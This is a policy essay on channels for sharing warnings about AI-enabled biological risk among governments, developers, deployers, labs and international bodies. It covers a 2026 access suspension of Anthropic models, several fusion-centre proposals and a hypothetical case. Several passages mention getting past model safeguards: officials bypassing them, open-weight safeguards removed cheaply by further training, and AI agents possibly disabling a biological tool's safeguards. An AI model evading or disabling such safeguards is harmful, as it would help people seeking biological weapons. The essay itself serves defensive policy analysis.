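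In December 2026 the American government handled a similar problem in cybersecurity fairly well, after AI companies told it about discoveries that affected the security of some encryption systems. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the NSA publicly recommended stronger defences, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others supported the advice. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something" but could not yet give all the details.

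Organisations could act on that advice without knowing the details, because new encryption standards already existed. Some biological defences don't require the details either. For example, a DNA manufacturer can screen its orders more carefully without knowing which plot prompted the warning. But an AI developer needs more detail to decide which answers its model should refuse.

### Eighteen days in June

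On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

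The dispute was mainly about hacking, not biology. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to get past the models' safeguards. The government published little of its reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself considered Mythos's hacking abilities dangerous enough to restrict. If one way around the safeguards existed, there could be others, and officials could not know how many people would find them during negotiations with the company. Officials may also have had evidence that they could not show to people without clearance.

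Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without any special technique. Before the release, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a method that bypassed them across a wide range of hacking tasks. In *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the same standard would "essentially halt" every developer's new releases.

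Outsiders cannot tell how serious the fault was, because Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in making it sound small and the government did not publish the evidence that would show it was large. Hersman, who favours closer cooperation between the two sides, says the government's handling of the controls seemed "punitive and arbitrary". Whoever was right about the fault, a company should not have to guess why the government has ordered it to restrict a product. The order also shut out foreign employees, some of whom might have been able to help repair the fault.

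The episode may discourage developers from telling governments about biological risks. A company that finds a weakness in its biological safeguards now has to consider that officials might take its product off the market for weeks. Hersman wants clear "firewalls" to stop officials from using shared information to punish companies. That is sensible for fines and lawsuits, but the public would expect the government to act if a developer reported that almost anyone could get dangerous biological help from its model. A workable rule might let officials suspend a model in an emergency but require them to explain their reasons to a cleared employee within, say, 48 hours. Anthropic might still have objected to such an order, but it would have known the reasons for it.

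### What came of the June memorandum?

A week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, doing joint research, helping to vet staff and improving protection for data centres. The deadline fell around the start of October.

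These cover much of what a biological channel would need, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI technology. One threat the memorandum names is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. An agency could therefore satisfy the memorandum by telling a developer who was trying to steal its model, without saying who was trying to misuse it. The memorandum does not mention biology and is not addressed to the health department.

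However, the memorandum does not forbid agencies to include biological threats. Hersman saw the 120-day task as a chance to create a permanent body, which she calls an AI Threat Fusion Center, for sharing such intelligence. The Energy Department could also build on NNSA's experience with Anthropic. Help with vetting would make it easier to share biological intelligence later, even if officials first used that help to protect data centres.

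The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A company in a long dispute with the government could therefore keep receiving warnings under such a contract only with special permission, which might make it reluctant to rely on those warnings.

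By early December the administration appeared not to have announced any of these partnerships. Some may exist in secret, particularly since the memorandum also called for a classified annex, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none were formed. But a smaller developer that wants to take part still has no public programme to approach.

ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the CIA has opened an office as its single point of contact for companies, and that the NSA planned to start setting up an AI centre in October. The CIA's office could make it easier to arrange briefings, but its main job is to bring in technology for the agency's own missions. The NSA has been asking companies for more, and in August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all'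 AI models, top official says*.

President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, covers biosecurity. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get past their safeguards. On 3 December, task force members met six companies that had signed the White House accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the resulting deadlines for internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews. None requires the government to tell the companies anything about the people who might misuse their models.

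## Who is left outside these arrangements?

Most of the channels described so far connect the American or British government with a few large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies run their models on computers they control, so they can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix filters. Other organisations that make or offer AI for biology can do only some of this, and most governments have no leading developer to talk to.

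### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing what they ask. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards with some further training, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

Those safeguards are often weak to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 prompts written by biologists with doctorates. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless questions, so open-weight developers could probably make their models refuse more without hindering much ordinary science.

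Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones, but not by much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that they trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. When they required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

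The estimate covers general ability, and nobody seems to have published one for biology. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI found a lag of four to five months on a narrower set of hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how much time a warning gives a government to prepare. If a developer finds substantial uplift a month before releasing a closed model, and open-weight models match it four months after release, a government told immediately has five months. But if the developer starts its uplift trial only at release and the trial takes five months, the warning comes a month after open-weight models have caught up.

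Something similar happened with Hong's trial, which ended in August 2025 and whose results appeared in February 2026. By then Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than o3, one of the models the participants had used, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make bioweapons.

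In five months, a DNA manufacturer could update its screening software and a health agency could check its stocks, but a government could do little that requires a new law or vaccine. A short warning is therefore most useful to people who already have a plan and are waiting for a reason to carry it out.

An open-weight developer needs to be warned of biological risks before it publishes a model. If it knew what level of ability other companies had found dangerous, and which tests revealed that level, it could remove some biology from the training data or offer the model only through its own servers. After publication, a report of a new way round the safeguards is of little use because users can already remove the safeguards. SecureBio gives its test to developers who ask for it and pass a check. This helps a little, but the test measures what a model refuses, not how much it could help someone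 cause harm.

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is convincing for a determined attacker, but a careless one may use whichever chatbot is already on their phone. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, so many people use them through hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together, which can monitor their customers even though the models' developers cannot.

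### Laboratories that publish design tools

Some AI models are trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins. Scientists use them mainly to develop medicines and study disease. Some of the best come from universities. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released a new open-source version of its protein-design tool, about ten times faster than the last. A university group may have a biosafety officer, but it is unlikely to have anyone who investigates users or knows whom to call in a security service.

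Some companies, including Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, don't let outsiders use their latest models. This makes misuse harder, but as Teran points out, it also makes it harder for anyone else to know what the models can do.

It is unclear how dangerous these tools are today. Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney, who is generally alarmed about open models, writes that the tools apparently cannot yet create or modify pathogens that would be dangerous at scale (*Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*). They have also been hard for non-specialists to use, but this may be changing because AI agents (models that can plan and operate other software) can now help someone choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret the results.

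The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining AI agents with biological tools may be riskier than using either alone. A safeguard built into a biological tool may not be enough, because an agent could ignore or disable it. Large AI companies cannot monitor the many biological tools made by others, and a protein laboratory has probably never seen an AI company's evaluation of its agents. Each may therefore consider its own product acceptable while nobody tests the two together.

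Before publication, the laboratory would need to know whether current agents can operate its tool and which of the tool's functions worry specialists. It could then leave certain data out of training, or publish the paper but offer the tool only through a website that checks its users' identities. Either choice disadvantages honest scientists, particularly those at institutions nobody has vetted. The protection may also be temporary, since the Forum thinks agents may become able to rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers.

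The laboratory also needs someone to ask about possible risks. A doctoral student who finds that a new tool does something alarming can tell a supervisor, but the supervisor may not know who handles such things either. Giving a small group the telephone number of a government biologist would cost very little and might be more useful than a classified briefing.

### Companies that build on another firm's model

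Suppose a software company sells an AI research assistant that runs on a large developer's model, and 5,000 scientists use it. All their requests may reach the developer through the software company's single account. If the developer's filter flags a worrying conversation, the developer may not know which scientist wrote it, and closing the account would cut off all the other scientists too.

The software company, as the deployer, can look up the user, their employer and perhaps the files they have uploaded. It can also see what the assistant does, which matters because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, signs of misuse by an agent may be spread across the tools it uses, the code it runs and the data it opens, with nothing alarming in any single message. But the deployer may not know that the developer's tests showed the model to be unusually good at the task this user keeps returning to.

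A deployer would therefore need a short description of the kinds of help that worried the developer, some warning signs and a named contact. With these, it could switch off a tool for one customer, ask the customer's employer whether the work is authorised or make a referral. In return, it could tell the developer what its own software adds to the model.

An AI developer and a company that deploys its model have little commercial reason to share safety information with each other. The developer would be describing its product's weaknesses to a buyer, and the deployer would be discussing its customers with a supplier that may sell a rival research assistant. Contracts could settle much of this in advance, for example by requiring each company to answer the other's safety questions within a day.

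A cloud host that only rents out computers may know who is paying and how much computing they use, but contracts or encryption often stop it from reading what they do. It can act on a name or an account that someone else has identified, but not on a description of suspicious biology questions. A company that hosts an open-weight model and answers requests with it can usually see more. It may also be the only company able to monitor that model's users, so it needs the same information as other deployers, even though the model's developer may have no evaluation to share.

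In Australia, The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) called for compulsory minimum standards for deployers as well as developers, clearer liability rules, and an incident reporting system. This would suit a country that uses foreign models, because its regulators can reach a local deployer more easily than a developer in California.

### Governments with no leading developer

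The Global Partnership, a G7-led group of about 30 countries that funds work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, has a plan to include more governments and companies. The plan came out of a June 2025 meeting at Wilton Park, the British Foreign Office's conference centre. Wilton Park's *Building an Integrated and Enduring WMD-RT Community of Practice* describes existing efforts on new technology as mostly "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". It also reports that many governments in the Global South still take little or no part, and that small technology firms and research scientists often don't realise how their inventions could help someone acquire a weapon.

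The plan begins by mapping the companies, universities, charities and governments whose work is relevant. The partnership would then teach each group about the risks, using models such as the FBI's workshops with amateur biology laboratories, and could lend staff between organisations to build trust. Wilton Park's *Developing Shared Awareness and Risk Management* adds regular reviews of new technology, exercises based on disguised real cases and, for private organisations of every size, a "clear, high-level picture" of who is seeking these weapons.

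That picture would give a university laboratory or a start-up some of the context that large developers also lack, but it would have to be vague because so many people would receive it. The plan also has no procedure for handling a particular finding, such as an office to receive it or a deadline for passing it on. People would be more likely to recognise a problem, but they would still have to work out whom to tell.

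*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held in Paris in February 2025. Participants wanted AI and biosecurity specialists to share information in ways that protect privacy, so that warnings come early. They also preferred "if-then" rules, under which a measurable result triggers an agreed response even if nobody can calculate the whole risk. A small health ministry could use such a rule without repeating the test, if someone told it the result. But the participants came from "advanced industrial economies", so the workshop is weak evidence of what other countries need or could afford.

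### INTERPOL and the Biological Weapons Convention

INTERPOL connects the police forces of almost every country. If an AI company in the United States refers a user who lives somewhere with no direct link to American investigators, INTERPOL can help pass the case on. It can also warn its members about a person, object or method that poses a serious and imminent threat. Its BioTracker system looks for early signs of biological threats in large amounts of data. INTERPOL's own staff cannot arrest anyone, and its constitution keeps it out of political and military matters, so it would find a state weapons programme very hard to handle. INTERPOL is better suited to information about users than to uplift findings, which rarely involve an imminent threat.

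The Biological Weapons Convention commits more than 180 countries not to develop or keep biological weapons and to ban them at home, so it covers states that INTERPOL cannot investigate. But it has no inspectors, and Goldsmith describes it as badly short of resources. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The convention places no direct duties on companies and has no technical body to receive and judge a developer's finding.

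Its members could still use their meetings to agree on what they expect of developers, for example that nobody publishes a model's parameters before testing it for biological uplift. That would take years, and the result might not bind anyone. The Australia Group, a smaller set of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, has already discussed AI and could probably move faster. But export controls generally exempt information that is already public, so they would do little to control a model once its developer had published it.

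### Does the US-China channel cover biology?

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. A warning sent only to American and British developers therefore does not reach some of the companies that most need it.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The passages that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from their announcements mention only "risks and benefits" and "incidents", not biological risk.

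The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, may have gone further. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports him as saying that the next step would be to agree protocols for several threats, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports much the same but seems to draw on Anadolu too, so it adds little confirmation. Bessent's words on CNBC, quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, mention uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and hackers, but not biology. "Non-state actors" could include bioterrorists, so the reports don't contradict each other.

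Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent listed sharing good practice in testing advanced models among the aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Such testing could cover biological uplift. Afterwards he described a spoken understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of it. Biology therefore seems a possible subject for the dialogue, but neither government has publicly promised to use the incident channel for it.

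The planned US-China AI incident channel might not carry an uplift finding. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into computers or shutting down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. An uplift trial would not count as an incident, just as it does not under the EU AI Act.

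Distrust is another obstacle. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). An American warning not to publish a model's parameters could easily look to them like an attempt to slow down a competitor.

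Unofficial talks between experts may be a better place to start. Teran considers them an effective channel on biosecurity and AI safety. In an interview in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a participant in one series of talks discussed the two sides' shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks. Such experts can compare methods and explain a result, but they cannot order a company to delay a release.

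### How many people should get a warning?

Each new member of a sharing group may protect more people, but it also adds readers who could leak a warning. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and eight of them receive a warning and block the dangerous help. An attacker who picks one model at random has a 20% chance of getting help, while one who tries all ten is certain to get it. Adding a ninth developer halves the first attacker's chance, but the second will still get help until the tenth joins and every model blocks it.

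If each developer has 20 readers, and each reader has the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of leaking used in the earlier example, adding the last two developers raises the yearly chance of a leak from about 15% to about 18%. That increase seems worth accepting, but only if the new members can act. A developer whose open-weight model is already on thousands of computers would add to the risk of a leak without being able to block anything. The same company might have been the most valuable member a month before it released the model.

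Restricting access to a small group may not keep others out. Teran mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic announcing that it would limit the model to vetted partners.

How widely a warning should be shared also depends on how much it reveals. Weaknesses in a named model should stay with the few people who can repair them, as in the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers. But a general warning that models above a certain level have given novices substantial help, and that developers should test for this before publishing, reveals little that companies don't already put in their system cards. Governments could send it to Chinese developers, university laboratories and health ministries, even though one of the recipients' governments might have a weapons programme.

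People outside the group would get the version with the least evidence, and they may have the most reason to doubt it. Sharing a test would help, because a developer in Beijing could run it on its own model instead of taking an American agency's word for the danger. Someone would still have to check who receives the test questions, as SecureBio does with its prompts.

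## Which new arrangements are proposed, and how would they handle the same case?

American think tanks have proposed several ways to decide who should receive a warning about AI and biology, and who should act on it. Hersman wants a new centre that works with classified intelligence. Others would give the job to an existing office. AI companies already run their own exchange.

### Hersman's fusion centre

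The AI Threat Fusion Center would be a permanent place for AI companies and American national security agencies to exchange classified information. Hersman wants it to start with biology, because there is fairly wide agreement that AI will raise biological risks and there is no established channel for sharing information about them. The centre would need secure buildings, computers and legal powers like those of an intelligence agency, but she leaves open which department would run it.

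Companies would tell the centre about patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and the models' answers, what their models can do, and signs that foreign governments are targeting them. They would withhold identifiable user records and commercial secrets. Agencies would contribute intelligence about who is seeking weapons and how. The centre's analysts would combine the information from companies and agencies, run classified tests of models, judge whether releasing particular information would be dangerous, and pass on warnings in a crisis. A finding of biological uplift and a report about a worrying user would reach the same people, which no publicly known American arrangement ensures today.

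Companies and agencies would share the cost, and company experts could serve for short periods, much as military reservists do. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits and export-control penalties. They would also help govern the centre, which should discourage agencies from collecting information and giving nothing back. But companies would then help run a body that assesses their own products, and Hersman doesn't say what would happen if a company disputed an assessment.

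She would bar anyone from using the shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action" and keep the centre out of foreign spying and domestic policing. She thinks a joint centre with allies would take too long to negotiate, so she prefers a network that links the American centre with bodies such as AISI. The partners she names include the CIA, the NSA and the defence department, but no health agency.

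### Using offices that already exist

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the White House make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the single "federal fusion point" for AI risk information. The office, which coordinates America's intelligence agencies, would collect the classified intelligence, while CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside testers. Combined warnings would then go to industry and to each federal agency's chief AI officer, at a classification level they could read.

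Rosen and Covino also want officials to agree in advance on warning signs that a capability is becoming dangerous, and on a response to each. In an emergency, a council could call on a reserve of outside experts, such as virologists, who already have clearances. This would save the time needed to vet them.

The administration has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI as well. He leads the Super Intelligence Force, which held its first meeting in October. In an interview the next day, Clayton linked many of AI's risks to cybersecurity and digital infrastructure (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). A developer with a biological finding could presumably contact his office, but the administration has not publicly invited developers to do so.

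Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), would instead make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. Under their plan, other agencies would keep their own specialists, and Congress would give CAISI $59.2 million a year, about six times its present budget. Rosen and Covino want at least $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, for a stronger institute called CAISI+ that would also coordinate the response to a crisis.

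Egan and colleagues would keep reporting voluntary for now but want officials to plan how to make it compulsory. One developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on CBRN assessments because doing so might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. A company that discloses a problem can also look more dangerous than a rival that stays silent about the same problem. Better offices and secure rooms would not change either incentive much.

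*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests that CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could receive sensitive findings and pass them to agencies able to respond. It also recommends that agencies share more intelligence with developers, and that government laboratories keep using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks. However, CSET is warier of secrecy than Hersman, and sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings.

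### RAND's wider net

In August 2026, Guerra's team at RAND started from the steps an attacker would have to take and proposed nine measures to make them harder (RAND, 2026). Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of customers and materials. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, tracing the culprit and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

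According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a careful attacker might try several AI models, approach several DNA manufacturers and buy equipment from different shops, so only someone who saw all the companies' reports could recognise a pattern. A centre whose only commercial members were AI companies would miss most of this activity.

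RAND's announcement does not say who should run the shared system. The strategy also concentrates on attacks at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, according to the host of a RAND podcast (RAND, 2026). Hersman and Nelson would give more attention to smaller, more likely attacks. A centre would need to decide early which attacks to prioritise, because that would determine which companies and scientists it recruited.

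### The counter-terrorism centre

Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center. Congress established it in law in 2004, after the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks found that agencies had failed to share what they knew. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work there together and can search one another's information. The centre can assign analysis and help with planning, but its director cannot legally command operations. Hersman values its secure systems, security-cleared staff and legal rules for handling information about Americans.

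The centre had a serious failure on Christmas Day 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria a month earlier, and agencies had other fragments of information about a plot. A White House review found that analysts could see enough of this information but had not put it together. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure across the government and concluded that the centre was not organised well enough to do its job. The centre later set up a group to pursue leads that no agency clearly owned.

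An AI centre could fail in the same way, holding every relevant report with nobody responsible for the next step. It would also start with two disadvantages. Terrorism analysts usually work with names, which the companies in Hersman's proposal would mostly withhold. The terrorism centre is also made up of government agencies, and nobody has tested its methods on rival companies that can leave whenever they like.

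### What companies got from cyber exchanges

The other precedent is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry-run group through which companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, warn each other and the government about cyber attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the government wanted to "get that relationship right" before starting it. The existing centre for technology companies, IT-ISAC, thinks a new organisation would duplicate its work.

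The exchanges are most useful when a warning contains something a computer can act on. CISA (2025) lists what it can do with a report from an AI company, including sharing ways to detect an attack, disrupting the attackers' servers and notifying the victims. A bank can block a malicious address within minutes of a warning, but a biological warning rarely comes with such an easy remedy.

Even in cybersecurity, official reviews have found that companies often take more information than they give. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that a federal system for automatically sharing signs of attacks had gained members, but few of them contributed, and the information often lacked the context companies needed to act on it. A second review, in 2024, found that the volume shared had fallen by about 93% between 2020 and 2022. One large federal contributor had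 left, which partly explains the drop and makes it weaker evidence about companies than it might seem. The reviewers also criticised the agency that runs the system for having no strategy to recruit members, which Information Security Media Group also reported.

Information from the government often arrives late as well. In 2023 Congress's auditors listed security restrictions and slow delivery among the long-standing obstacles to sharing information about cyber threats. These results are discouraging because the field had thousands of attacks to learn from and, at the time, a law protecting companies that shared information.

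Biotechnology already has an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). In May 2023 it held a two-day exercise with a university laboratory, but the exercise was about a cyber attack on the industry (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, *Going Viral*, 2023). The closest thing to an exchange on AI-enabled biological risk is the March 2025 agreement between leading AI developers, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum warned in a later issue brief (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will bring penalties, lawsuits or commercial harm. There seems to be no independent review of the exchange, so outsiders can't tell how much its members share.

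### One case under three designs

Suppose Larch, an invented AI company, plans to release a model in five weeks and has just finished a trial. Of the 60 novices who used the model, 24 completed a harmless laboratory task, compared with 12 of the 60 who used only the internet. The model seems to double the success rate, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 times the internet-only rate.

In the same week, a reviewer at Larch sees that a user of its current model keeps rewording a biology question after refusals, and a reviewer at another company, Alder, notices similar behaviour on its own service. Neither user has threatened anybody. The two users are friends working together, and a foreign intelligence service has told the US government that two people are looking for help from someone with laboratory training.

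| | Classified fusion centre | Technical institute | Industry exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns about the trial | Cleared analysts and company staff within days; other developers receive a short summary | The institute's testers within days; health and defence agencies a few weeks later | Other member companies, if Larch decides to tell them |
| Who learns about the accounts | The same analysts, but without the users' names | Probably nobody outside the two companies | Safety staff at other member companies, perhaps the same day |
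| Who could link them to the foreign report | The centre's analysts | An intelligence agency, if someone asks it | Nobody |
| Who may act | Larch and Alder; the police only by another route | Larch, and any agency that receives the finding | Member companies |

The timings are guesses, and real organisations might be slower.

An analyst at the fusion centre might remember the foreign report and notice that the two sets of questions are similar. She could urge both companies to watch the accounts and send all developers an unclassified warning to test for the same kind of help. Larch would have five weeks to improve its safeguards.

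But the analyst doesn't know who the users are. The two companies could use a shared secret key to turn each customer's email address or payment card number into a scrambled code, so that she could check for matches without seeing the details. This would reveal when one person had two accounts. The two friends have different addresses and cards, so their codes would not match. She would still have to ask somebody for their names.

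At the technical institute, CAISI's scientists could test the model and look for faults in the trial, if Larch gave them the data. They would probably be the best judges of how much the result meant for a real attack, and could explain it to health planners, who might otherwise hear only that the model was "dangerous". But they would probably never hear about the user accounts, because a customer's behaviour is not a test result. Larch would have to decide on its own whether to call the police about one persistent user, and would quite likely just ban the account. Rosen and Covino's arrangement would do better, because the intelligence director's office could supply the foreign report, but the companies would still need a way to report users.

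The industry exchange would be the fastest. Larch could post the wording its user had tried, and Alder's staff might recognise it that afternoon. Both companies could repair their filters before any official read about the case. Larch would be less likely to discuss the trial, since that would tell its competitors that its next product had a serious problem. The companies' lawyers might also worry about competition law. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says gaps in official guidance have made AI companies cautious about cooperating against rivals that copy their models.

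Once both companies had closed the accounts, the friends could switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found removing them "pretty trivial and low-cost". No member of the exchange would have the foreign report or be obliged to tell the government anything. NIST's slides for a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also distinguish continuous sharing, which helps people learn, from a formal report to a designated authority.

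A country could have all three, and they would cover one another's gaps fairly well. The exchange could spread the technical fix, the institute could judge the trial, and the fusion centre could deal with the users. But people like Larch's reviewer might have to explain the same events three times. A single report that officials passed to the other two bodies would help, but only if Larch had agreed beforehand who could see each part.

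### Can a centre closed to the police stop an attacker?

The centre in this example has good reason to suspect two people but no power to act against them. Hersman's rule against "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action" might protect only the companies, so that Larch could not face a fine over what it had reported. Or it might stop the police from using the material against anyone, including the friends. She wants agencies to respond rapidly to misuse, which suggests the narrower meaning, but she also wants to isolate the centre from domestic law enforcement, which suggests the broader one.

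American agencies have had trouble with an unclear rule like this before. In August 2001 an FBI agent wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the 9/11 hijackers a few weeks later. Colleagues told him he couldn't, because he was a criminal investigator and the information came from intelligence. The 9/11 commission found that his colleagues had misunderstood the rules, which were so complicated that people assumed they forbade more than they did. Staff at an AI centre who feared breaking a promise to the companies could easily make the same mistake.

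Larch could still go to the police itself, because the barrier would apply only to the centre's data, not the company's own records. The centre might tell Larch that the account deserved another look without saying why. That would help a little, but a detective would then receive only a report about some odd biology questions, without the foreign intelligence that made them alarming. If the centre told Larch what to search for, a court might also decide that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant.

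A clearer rule would protect companies and users differently. Officials could not use a company's report to fine or sue it, except perhaps if the company had lied. Officials could pass information about a user to the FBI when the centre's analysts judged there was a credible threat to life, and the companies would then give the FBI the names. Someone outside the centre, such as a judge, could review each case soon afterwards. Under this rule, the FBI could receive both the account reports and the foreign report while the friends were still looking for help.

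The drawback is that users could no longer assume a company would share their conversations only to improve its filters, and some companies might contribute less as a result. This seems acceptable if the threshold is high and the centre publishes each year how many cases it passes on, because it would be hard to defend a centre that recognised a plot but could not get the police to act.

### A seat for health agencies

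None of the proposals explicitly gives health agencies a permanent place. Rosen and Covino would send warnings to "defender agencies" such as CISA, which protects computers. CNAS and CSET would have a lead office work with whichever agencies were relevant. RAND's strategy gives health work more importance. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that the strategy treats outbreak preparation as a way to deter attackers, who gain less if doctors can contain the disease quickly.

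A written summary might be enough to share the trial result. Health planners could learn from it that a new model had doubled novices' success at one kind of task, and roughly how sure the testers were. But if writing and approving the summary took three weeks, that would use up about a seventh of the five months' warning in the earlier example about open-weight models. The summary might also leave out the detail that planners most needed.

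A summary also passes information in only one direction. Suppose a hospital in the friends' city reports an unusual infection. A health official at the centre could check other hospitals' figures for that city without revealing why she was asking. If she worked elsewhere and had seen only a general summary about AI, she would have no reason to look at that city. The infection would very probably be natural, and an official at the centre might establish this before the police alarmed anybody.

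The counter-terrorism centre's Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team is a useful precedent. It brings in local police officers, firefighters and health workers on temporary postings to help turn intelligence into advice that their colleagues at home can read. An AI centre could do the same with one or two cleared officials from CDC, and could call in the agriculture department when a threat concerned animals or crops. These officials could not tell their own agencies everything they learned, but they could write the summaries, and they would know what an epidemiologist or a vaccine buyer could do with them.

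### Who checks the evidence?

Larch's result is less certain than it sounds, because the interval would have included no effect if three of the 24 successful novices had failed. Without the numbers, readers of a classified assessment that gave only the finding "substantial uplift" could not work this out. They might restrict a useful model, or spend money on the wrong defence, because a few participants were lucky. Secrecy could also hide a badly run trial that had missed a real danger. Rodriguez and colleagues changed the interpretation of Hong's trial only because they could read the participants' conversations and notebooks.

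One remedy is to give independent reviewers security clearances. In a proposal about hacking tests, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work mainly for the government under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The extra review would take time, but it could happen alongside the developer's work on safeguards and need not delay it. For biology, the government would have to choose centres with the right scientists.

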